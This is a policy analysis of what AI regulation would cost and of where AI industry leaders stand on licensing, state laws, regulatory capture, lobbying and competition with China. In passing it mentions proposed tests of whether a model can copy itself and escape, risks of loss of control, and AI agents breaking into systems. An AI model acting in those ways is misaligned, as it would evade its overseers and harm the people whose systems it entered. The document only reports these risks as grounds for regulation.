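The best-known estimate of what a patchwork of state laws would cost is about privacy. Castro, Dascoli and Diebold (2022), in ITIF's *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws*, estimated that 50 separate state privacy laws would cost out-of-state businesses a total of $98 billion to $112 billion a year. Only about 20 states have passed a comprehensive privacy law, and such laws cover many ordinary businesses. The estimate is a reasonable warning about rules for everyone who uses AI, but it is very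 little evidence of what rules for a handful of developers would cost.

Even if all 50 states passed a version of the RAISE Act and a developer could not reuse any paperwork from one state in another, compliance would cost it about $14 million in the first year, assuming 2,810 hours per state at $100 an hour. A company with $17 billion in quarterly revenue takes in that much in about two hours. In practice, a developer can meet most of New York's requirements with the documents it wrote for California. Conflicting rules would be a bigger problem, for example if one state required a safeguard that another prohibited.

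Rules about uses cost much more in total. California's economists studied draft privacy rules that would have made businesses assess risks and let customers opt out of important automated decisions. They expected a risk assessment to cost each business $6,768 in the first year, and the changes for automated decisions $21,874 to $32,810. Because nobody knew how many of the 52,326 businesses under the privacy law would be affected, the economists averaged three scenarios, which gave first-year totals of $207 million for risk assessments and $835 million for automated decisions.

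Rinehart argues that averaging the scenarios understates the worst case, and that small firms would have to hire consultants at more than twice the assumed wage. Both points are fair. But the article's ten-year totals, $4 billion to $7 billion for risk assessments and $18 billion to $28 billion for automated decisions, appear to be ten times too high. For risk assessments, the article gives $207 million for the first year and $31 million to $62 million for each later year, which adds up to between $486 million and $765 million over ten years before discounting. The figures for automated decisions have the same error.

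After correction, the two rules together would cost about $2.3 billion to $3.5 billion over ten years. California later narrowed the rules, so the final cost should be lower. By comparison, if ten large developers each needed the chatbots' highest estimate of hours for the RAISE Act, they would spend about $17 million over ten years. This supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's doubt that rules for uses are less burdensome than rules for models. A rule for uses may still be worth more, since it can protect millions of people who apply for jobs and loans.

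### A fixed cost of $5 million

Rules that treat every company the same can still favour large ones, because some costs hardly depend on size. Renda and colleagues assumed that half the cost of setting up and auditing a quality system was fixed. On that assumption, a company with 50 employees would spend about four-fifths as much in the first year as one with 100.

Suppose a frontier law costs every developer $5 million a year. This is far above the estimates for the RAISE Act, but it could pay for a small compliance team and serious testing. With a threshold of $500 million in yearly revenue, as in California and New York, the cost changes as follows.

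| Revenue | Share of revenue if all pay | Share with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 25% | Lighter duties only |
| $499 million | 1% | Lighter duties only |
| $501 million | 1% | 1% |
| $17 billion (Anthropic, one quarter) | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The smallest firm would probably have to close, sell itself or stop developing frontier AI if the law had no threshold. The threshold removes that disadvantage for small developers and may help them a little.

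A revenue threshold can discourage firms just below it from growing. A company that grows from $499 million to $501 million gains $2 million in revenue but takes on $5 million in compliance costs. If it keeps 10 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it needs about $50 million of additional revenue to cover those costs. A slow-growing company might therefore decide to stay below the threshold. An AI developer that doubles its revenue every year would go from $500 million to $550 million in about seven weeks, so it has little reason to hold back.

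Delay is harder to fix with a revenue threshold. If a licence takes three months, the largest company loses the most revenue, but it can keep selling its older models and borrow against future sales. A new company may run out of money while it waits. Exempting small firms from licensing would solve this, but it would also let them release dangerous models unchecked.

### Studies of regulation and innovation

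The closest evidence on licensing comes from medical devices. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, compared the first company to enter a new category of high-risk device with the companies that followed it. The FDA took 7.2 months (34 per cent) longer to approve the first device than later ones. Stern calculated that this delay costs at least 7 per cent of the total expense of bringing such a device to market. Small firms were less likely to be the first to enter a category.

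Approval became much faster once the FDA had published objective guidelines for a category, which suggests that uncertainty about the required evidence caused much of the delay. How new the technology was had little effect. The finding is relevant to licences for frontier models, where tests and pass marks are still unsettled, and it supports publishing the standards before requiring the licence. The dollar cost is harder to apply to frontier models, because a device can stay on sale for many years, whereas a model that waited an extra seven months might be out of date by the time it was approved. Stern's study has no bearing on laws such as SB 53 that do not make anyone wait.

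The most alarming numbers come from privacy law. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, examined 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. After the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018, about a third of the available apps left the store, and the number of new ones fell by half. Using a model of the app market, Janssen and colleagues estimated that consumers would eventually get about a third less benefit from apps than they would have without the law.

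No app needed a licence, so this is good evidence that a law can keep products off the market without requiring permission. It applies mainly to rules that cover everyone who uses AI, such as the EU's high-risk duties. It is much weaker evidence about frontier laws, because a hobbyist may delete an app to avoid reading a new law, but a company that has spent $1 billion on a model will hire a lawyer to read it. The study also measures lost apps better than gained privacy, and some of the missing apps may have made money only by misusing people's data.

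Large firms gained market share under the same law. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) followed more than 27,000 websites and their outside suppliers of tools for advertising and measuring visits. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15 per cent fewer of these suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to keep the biggest ones, especially those owned by Google and Facebook, and market concentration rose by 17 per cent. Most of the effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, though it lasted in advertising.

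Something similar could happen if banks and hospitals became responsible for the AI models they buy. A cautious hospital would choose a famous developer because its lawyers could defend that choice more easily. A size threshold for developers would not prevent this, because the pressure comes from customers. A trusted public test that small developers could also pass would help more.

Many French labour rules take effect when a company reaches 50 employees. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023) used government records on French firms and their patents, and found a sharp drop in the share of innovating firms just below that threshold. Firms just below it also increased their patenting less than others did when demand for their products grew. In the paper's model, the rules acted like a tax of about 2.5 per cent on profits and lowered innovation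 across the economy by 5 to 6 per cent. Nearly all of the lost innovation was incremental, and the rules hardly affected radical inventions.

Thousands of French firms were near the threshold, and they had years to decide whether to hire a fiftieth employee. Very few frontier developers have revenue near $500 million, and those that do are usually growing fast. The French result should therefore matter little for SB 53 or the RAISE Act today. It would matter much more if legislators lowered the threshold to cover hundreds of small firms with dangerous models. The finding about radical inventions is reassuring, but it concerns labour rules, and a safety regulator might be most suspicious of radically new models.

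Together, the studies support the claim that rules favour large firms when the rules make no allowance for size and have high fixed costs, long waits or unclear standards. This is a stronger objection to licensing and broad rules on how AI is used than to the frontier laws now in force in California and soon to apply in New York.

### Costs and the harm avoided

Even a high cost can be worth paying if a rule prevents enough harm. Encode, a group that sponsored SB 53, argued in a letter of support that the cost was "greatly outweighed by the benefits of avoiding catastrophic harm" (Encode, 2025). That claim depends on how likely the law is to prevent a catastrophe, which nobody knows.

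One can still calculate how much a rule would have to achieve to justify its cost. Suppose that ten developers each spend $5 million a year complying with a disclosure law, and that a disaster would cost $100 billion. The law costs $50 million a year in total, so it pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of a disaster by 0.05 percentage points, which is equivalent to preventing one disaster every 2,000 years on average. Suppose instead that a licence costs developers and their customers $5 billion a year, mostly through delay. It would have to lower the yearly chance by 5 percentage points, which is equivalent to preventing one disaster every 20 years.

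On these numbers, even somebody who thinks a disaster very unlikely could support the disclosure law. The licence makes sense only if the danger is high and the licensing authority is good at reducing it. If each developer has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year, as in the example of the $300 million precaution, ten developers would cause an average of one disaster every ten years. A licence would have to halve that risk to break even. But if the disaster were a pandemic that cost $10 trillion, the licence would need to lower the yearly chance by only 0.05 percentage points to break even.

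There is no good measure of the harm that rules prevent, because a prevented disaster leaves no record. The cost estimates are rough, and some are wrong by a factor of ten, but observing what companies spend can improve them. The comparison also misses some everyday benefits. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* notes that adding up compliance costs does not show how rules affect consumers' trust, which could lead more people to use AI.

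Governments could measure the burden of compliance properly. California could ask the developers covered by SB 53 each year how many hours they spent on it and whether it delayed any release. A licensing authority could publish how long each decision took. This information wouldn't settle how likely a catastrophe is, but legislators would no longer have to rely on a think tank's calculation or a chatbot's guess for the burden of compliance, which can be observed.

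## What AI companies and their leaders have argued

The companies that would bear most of these costs disagree about whether to accept them. Nvidia's chief executive wants no new laws, while Anthropic's chief executive wants the government to be able to block the release of a model. OpenAI's chief executive has asked for licences, warned against them, and most recently proposed limits on how capable AI may become.

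### The innovation-first case

Nvidia sells most of the chips that train frontier models. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a conference in San Francisco on 15 September 2026, "We don't need any new laws. We don't need new regulations" (Stanciuc, 2026, *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). He argued that market forces already manage the risks, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations* (Ingham, 2026). He said developers should move as fast as they can and pause if they feel they are losing control.

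Market forces give a developer a reason to avoid faults that annoy its customers, but a much weaker reason to prevent harm to others, such as a hospital that a criminal attacks with the developer's model.

Two days later, Huang gave a fuller version of this argument at a meeting that King Charles hosted in Scotland. Stanciuc (2026), in *Regulate the products*, reports that Huang called social media a product and AI a technology that underlies products, and said lawmakers should regulate the products. Health care and transport already have rules, and legislators could add to them where something goes wrong. Huang also blamed AI's current security problems on products released before they were ready. He wanted strict testing in sealed laboratories before release, as a company would test a car or an aircraft engine.

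Huang agrees with supporters of licensing that testing should come before release, but disagrees with them about who should judge the results. His example of the aircraft engine fits his position poorly, because American law requires a regulator to certify a new engine design before airlines can use it.

IBM has made a more demanding version of the same argument. Its "precision regulation", which Christina Montgomery presented to the Senate in 2023, would apply the strictest rules to the riskiest uses. Later that year IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, asked Congress to regulate the risks of AI rather than its algorithms, and to reject a licensing system. But Krishna also wanted the companies that create and deploy AI to remain liable for harm. This position fits Shavell's economic analysis of ordinary harms better than a plain request for no new laws would.

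The American government took a similar argument to the G20 in September 2026. Under its Carolina Principles, countries would apply existing law first and write new rules only for "novel" situations that existing law cannot handle, according to TechRadar's *US and AI bosses ask G20 not to regulate AI*. That exception could be very large, because someone who thinks existing regulators cannot give orders to a model's developer could accept the principles and still support a new law. Among the industry's speakers, Elon Musk complained that European rules were holding back technology, while Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, urged governments to establish safety testing.

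The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz owns stakes in many AI start-ups, and its co-founder Marc Andreessen has made the best-known argument that requiring permission to build AI favours large firms. His *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) compares campaigners for AI regulation to the Baptists and bootleggers who supported Prohibition. The Baptists believed that alcohol was harmful, and the bootleggers profited from the ban. Andreessen thought the bootleggers in AI were executives who wanted a cartel protected by the government. He would let large companies, start-ups and open-source developers all build AI as fast as they could. The firm's policy staff have since asked lawmakers to regulate how people use AI instead of how developers build it.

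Andreessen also makes the harshest argument against delay. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, from the same year, calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder" if somebody slowed the AI down. "Murder" is an absurd word for the actions of an official who is trying to prevent other deaths, but he is right that delay can cause deaths, and a licensing authority should count the people a delayed model would have helped. That number depends on whether older models, which would stay on sale, could do the same work, and on what else delays the benefits. New drugs typically spend seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline, so reforming drug approval could save much more time than abolishing a three-month review of models.

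Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued for open models in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024). He wrote that publishing a model's weights lets more people examine it and stops a few companies from controlling the technology. He also argued that secrecy would not keep the weights from China, because spies could steal them, but would deny access to American start-ups and universities. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it published, which comes close to admitting that some abilities should not spread freely.

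### Altman's four positions

When Senator John Kennedy asked Sam Altman at a May 2023 hearing what rules he would write, Altman proposed an agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capability and could take the licence away. He also wanted safety standards, such as a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape, and independent audits. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, published the same month, Altman and two other OpenAI founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, called for strong public oversight of the most powerful systems but warned against "applying similar standards to technology far below this bar" (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*).

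In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. He asked for one light federal framework in place of many state laws. Since 2023, a new administration that opposed regulation had taken office, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that rivalled OpenAI's, and OpenAI's American competitors had caught up. None of these changes shows that the dangers Altman described in 2023 had become smaller.

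OpenAI moved partly back towards licensing in its June 2026 blueprint for a federal law. The law would require developers to submit their most capable models for evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre. However, the centre could not block a release, and a developer could release its model if the centre missed its deadline. Federal rules modelled on those of California, New York and Illinois would replace the state laws.

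Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, reviews the blueprint line by line and finds that its parts would take effect in the wrong order. Congress could remove the state laws immediately, but there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or self-improvement, and the blueprint never defines the "severe risk" that triggers several of its duties. States could therefore lose working laws before the federal system functions. Khan adds that the evaluation would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff to keep up with them. The blueprint preserves liability for severe harm, without a blanket safe harbour, but addresses this in a single principle.

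Altman and Brockman proposed "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, AI laboratories would agree on the limits and have to show adequate safeguards before exceeding each one. The suggested metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

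The proposal is stricter than a release licence in that it would limit what companies build as well as what they sell. However, perplexity is a weak measure on which to base a limit. On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text.

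Altman's positions differ most in who could stop a release. In 2023 it was a federal agency, and in 2025 it was nobody outside the company. Under the June blueprint, officials would receive the test results but have no veto, and the November proposal relies on an agreement among laboratories. Altman may be asking for whatever suits OpenAI at the time, but he might also have arrived at the last two proposals because he believed that AI was becoming more dangerous and doubted that Congress would act.

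### Microsoft and Anthropic ask for a veto

Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023), published nine days after Altman's first testimony, proposed that a new agency license both highly capable models and the data centres that run them. By November 2024, Microsoft's leaders had signed a joint statement with Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz, which said that governments should regulate only if the benefits exceed the costs and should concentrate on misuse.

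Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, has since returned to something like the first position. In October 2026 he told the BBC that a washing machine was subject to more safety rules than AI, and proposed three measures, according to *Microsoft's Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK* (Constantin, 2026). Companies would need an emergency brake for AI that controls critical infrastructure or autonomous devices. They would have to write incident reports and tell the victims if their agents broke into somebody's systems, a rule that would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. Governments would also have to approve frontier models before release, which Smith called the most important measure. He wanted Britain to lead because he thinks UK AISI is the best in the world at testing models. Smith had also complained about Washington's unpublished rules, so he objected to the secrecy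 rather than to government approval itself.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, explains why he came to support stricter regulation. He says that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so a detailed law would probably have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws, which would supply evidence for stricter ones. Amodei thinks Mythos Preview supplied that evidence. He now wants frontier models to be tested and audited as aircraft are, and wants the government to have the power to block or reverse a release that does not meet high safety standards.

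Quartz reported that the accompanying proposal would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations if their developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. It covers biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI research. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that independent testers would assess the models and an agency could act on the results. In ABC News' *Anthropic CEO calls for stronger regulation of AI* (2026), Amodei said the government would use the blocking power "in a narrow way". Two days after the essay appeared, every customer lost access to Fable 5 because of the Commerce Department's letter.

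Amodei agrees with the innovation-first camp about most applications. He worries that regulators of medicines and other products will be too slow to keep up with what AI produces, and worries less that they will miss important risks. His disagreement with Huang is therefore mainly about general models rather than the products companies build with them.

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, relied more on the industry. He committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. He also asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that laboratories could discuss safety standards. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, called this "a cartel by any other name". His objection is reasonable for rules that the largest laboratories write in private, but it would apply much less to a public agency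 whose criteria Cohere could read and challenge.

In November Amodei set out principles for legislation, this time including "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Amodei warned against trusting large technology companies to regulate themselves.

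### Who would gain

Each of these positions fits the business of the company behind it.

| Company | Main business in AI | What its leaders favour | How that could help the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips | Existing law, with testing by companies | More developers buy more chips |
| Meta | Advertising, with its own models | Open models and few rules for developers | Avoids dependence on rivals' models |
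| Andreessen Horowitz | Stakes in start-ups | Rules for uses | Lower costs for firms it partly owns |
| Cohere | Models for businesses and governments | No joint standards by the largest laboratories | Larger rivals cannot set its terms |
| IBM | Business software and consulting | Rules for high-risk uses, and liability | Sells tools that help customers comply |
| Microsoft | Cloud computing and office software | Sign-off before release | Cautious customers may trust AI more |
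| OpenAI | Closed models | Federal tests without a veto | One set of rules and little waiting |
| Anthropic | Closed models | Power to block unsafe releases | Slows less careful rivals |

Salesforce, which mostly builds applications on other companies' models, would rather leave the problem to its suppliers and the courts. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, told AI companies to regulate themselves or get sued, according to *Salesforce's Marc Benioff to AI industry* (Herrera, 2026). A company can also have interests on both sides. Nvidia and Microsoft have both agreed to invest billions of dollars in Anthropic, and Nvidia could lose goodwill because of Huang's criticism of its customers.

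A commercial motive is a reason to check an argument, but it does not make the argument wrong. Whether hospitals have adequate regulators does not depend on what Huang sells. Arguments that go against the speaker's interest deserve somewhat more weight. In 2023, for example, Microsoft asked for a licensing requirement that would have applied to its own data centres.

Critics usually accuse AI companies that ask for regulation of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the rules serve the industry instead of the public. Huang told Axios (2026) that some companies, which he didn't name, hoped for regulations "to their advantage". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition could make AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. The timing of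 the companies' requests fits the accusation, since OpenAI asked for licences in 2023, when it led the market, and Anthropic asked for a veto in 2026, after overtaking OpenAI.

Anthropic also gave cautious support to SB 1047 in 2024, when it was well behind its competitors, so timing alone does not explain its support for regulation. The thresholds in its proposal also suggest that it is not seeking regulatory capture. A company that wanted to keep out newcomers would choose a low threshold to impose compliance costs on small rivals, whereas Anthropic's would cover itself and its largest competitors. Its request for an antitrust exemption is more suspicious, because the companies that set the standards could choose ones they already meet.

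Capture can also leave an industry with too few rules, or none. Daniel Carpenter, the historian of the FDA, and his co-editor David Moss call it "corrosive capture" when an industry persuades the government to weaken or abandon regulation. Nvidia, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz are open to this charge, just as Anthropic and Microsoft are open to the charge of capture through more rules.

Legislators can best protect against both kinds of capture through the details of a law, such as who writes the tests, who pays the testers, whether a small company can appeal, and whether former officials may go straight to work for a developer. Khan warns that a regulator that keeps updating its own standards is always open to influence from the companies that understand the technology best. Public consultation and published reasons would make that influence easier to see.

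### Lobbying and election money

Federal disclosures show that Meta spent about $26 million in 2025 on lobbying about AI and many other subjects. Nvidia spent about $5 million, several times as much as the year before, and OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million.

Election spending is much larger. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes most state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. The main donors were Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman and Brockman's wife, Anna. Brockman helped pay for this campaign against state AI laws about a year before he proposed limits on superintelligence. These positions are compatible if he wants federal or international limits, but the campaign has made it riskier for politicians to propose limits of any kind. Meta set up its own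 committees for state elections and had committed about $65 million by February 2026.

That month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Leading the Future, which funds the opposing side, had raised more than six times that amount. In June Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's legislative proposals on testing and jobs.

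Results in individual races have been mixed. In the Illinois primaries of March 2026, Leading the Future supported former members of Congress Melissa Bean, who won, and Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost. A group with money from Public First Action spent more than $1 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who narrowly won her primary. These results are hard to attribute to this spending, because other groups also spent heavily and most of the advertisements were not about AI.

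The industry has had mixed success in influencing legislation. Its biggest request, a federal moratorium on state AI laws, failed in the Senate in 2025. In New York, Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, as its first target when he ran for Congress. Governor Hochul signed the act a month later, but only after negotiations that followed heavy lobbying. The signed version dropped the provision closest to a licence, a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and reduced the largest fine from $30 million to $3 million.

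Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and Stanton reports the view that the result was a message from voters "unhappy about AI". Leading the Future supports candidates from both parties, so the result was not simply a defeat for it. Congress has still passed neither a national ban on state AI laws nor a licensing system, and companies that want no new federal duties have so far got their way.

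### Would rules hand the lead to China?

The argument about foreign rivals is that China is close behind and that American rules would let it overtake the United States. The evidence for the first claim is good. In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

The second claim depends on what a rule delays. If a licence added three months to every American release without slowing research or training, a seven-month lead in released products would shrink to four months and stay there, because each new model would be late by the same three months. If a rule instead slowed development by 10 per cent, the United States would lose about 1.2 months of its lead every year, and the lead would be gone in about six years. The China argument is therefore much stronger against development licences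 and long pauses than against a short review before release.

Even the first loss would be mostly commercial. A release licence could let the American armed forces use a model while the public waits for it. Customers abroad might choose a Chinese model in the meantime, and some would not come back. But a Chinese developer cannot train its model on the outputs of an American model that is not yet on sale, so a delay would also hold back some imitators.

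Chinese developers have gotten this close despite their country's own approval system for chatbots, and they complain more about hardware than about that system. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was American restrictions on advanced chips and had never been money.

Nvidia has an obvious interest here. In August 2025 the White House announced a deal that would let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips in China and give the US government 15 per cent of the proceeds (Fortune, 2025). Huang argues that such sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, and that refusing them would help China's own chip makers. He may be right in the long run, but if a few months' lead is important enough to rule out safety reviews, it would also seem to rule out selling China the equipment China says it lacks.

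Amodei also fears China but reaches the opposite conclusion. "I don't trust China at all," he told ABC News, and he wants tighter controls on chips so that democracies have time to be careful. His plan is more consistent, but it depends on controls that smugglers and Chinese chip makers are both working to defeat. It would also make it harder to cooperate with China. Some cooperation has begun, and the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. China had also reportedly signed up to the Carolina Principles, though it had not confirmed this. A government that refuses any rule because its rival will not wait should at least ask whether the rival would accept the same rule.

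### Would licences shut out start-ups?

Andreessen's claim about start-ups is true of some licences but not of most current frontier laws. A long wait for approval can discourage small firms, as the study of medical devices suggested, but the laws in California and New York do not make developers wait for approval and mostly exempt small ones.

Few start-ups train frontier models, and the cost of computing keeps out far more competitors than the current laws do. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that the cost of the largest training runs had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027. Even the $5 million a year assumed earlier for compliance is half a per cent of that.

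A revenue threshold would exempt new companies that have a great deal of money but hardly any sales. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by a former OpenAI executive, raised $2 billion in 2025 in a round led by Andreessen Horowitz, before it had released a product. The testing bill from Hawley and Blumenthal has no revenue threshold and would cover such a company as soon as it trained a large enough model. Anthropic's proposal would cover it once it spent more than $1 billion a year on research. Khan compares the point at which a start-up enters the frontier to a "tollbooth", where it would suddenly have to pay for audits and evaluations. A licensing requirement would also make the start-up wait for approval.

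Those burdens are a good reason to set a short deadline for decisions and to pay for a newcomer's first evaluation with public money, but not to exempt well-funded newcomers altogether.

Most AI start-ups build applications on other companies' models and would never apply for a licence. Licensing would delay their access to new models, as it would for their larger competitors. They have more to fear from rules that stop American developers from publishing weights, since a start-up can run an open model on its own computers without paying the developer for access. Under such rules, many would probably switch to Chinese open models, which they could download even if the US government had not tested them.
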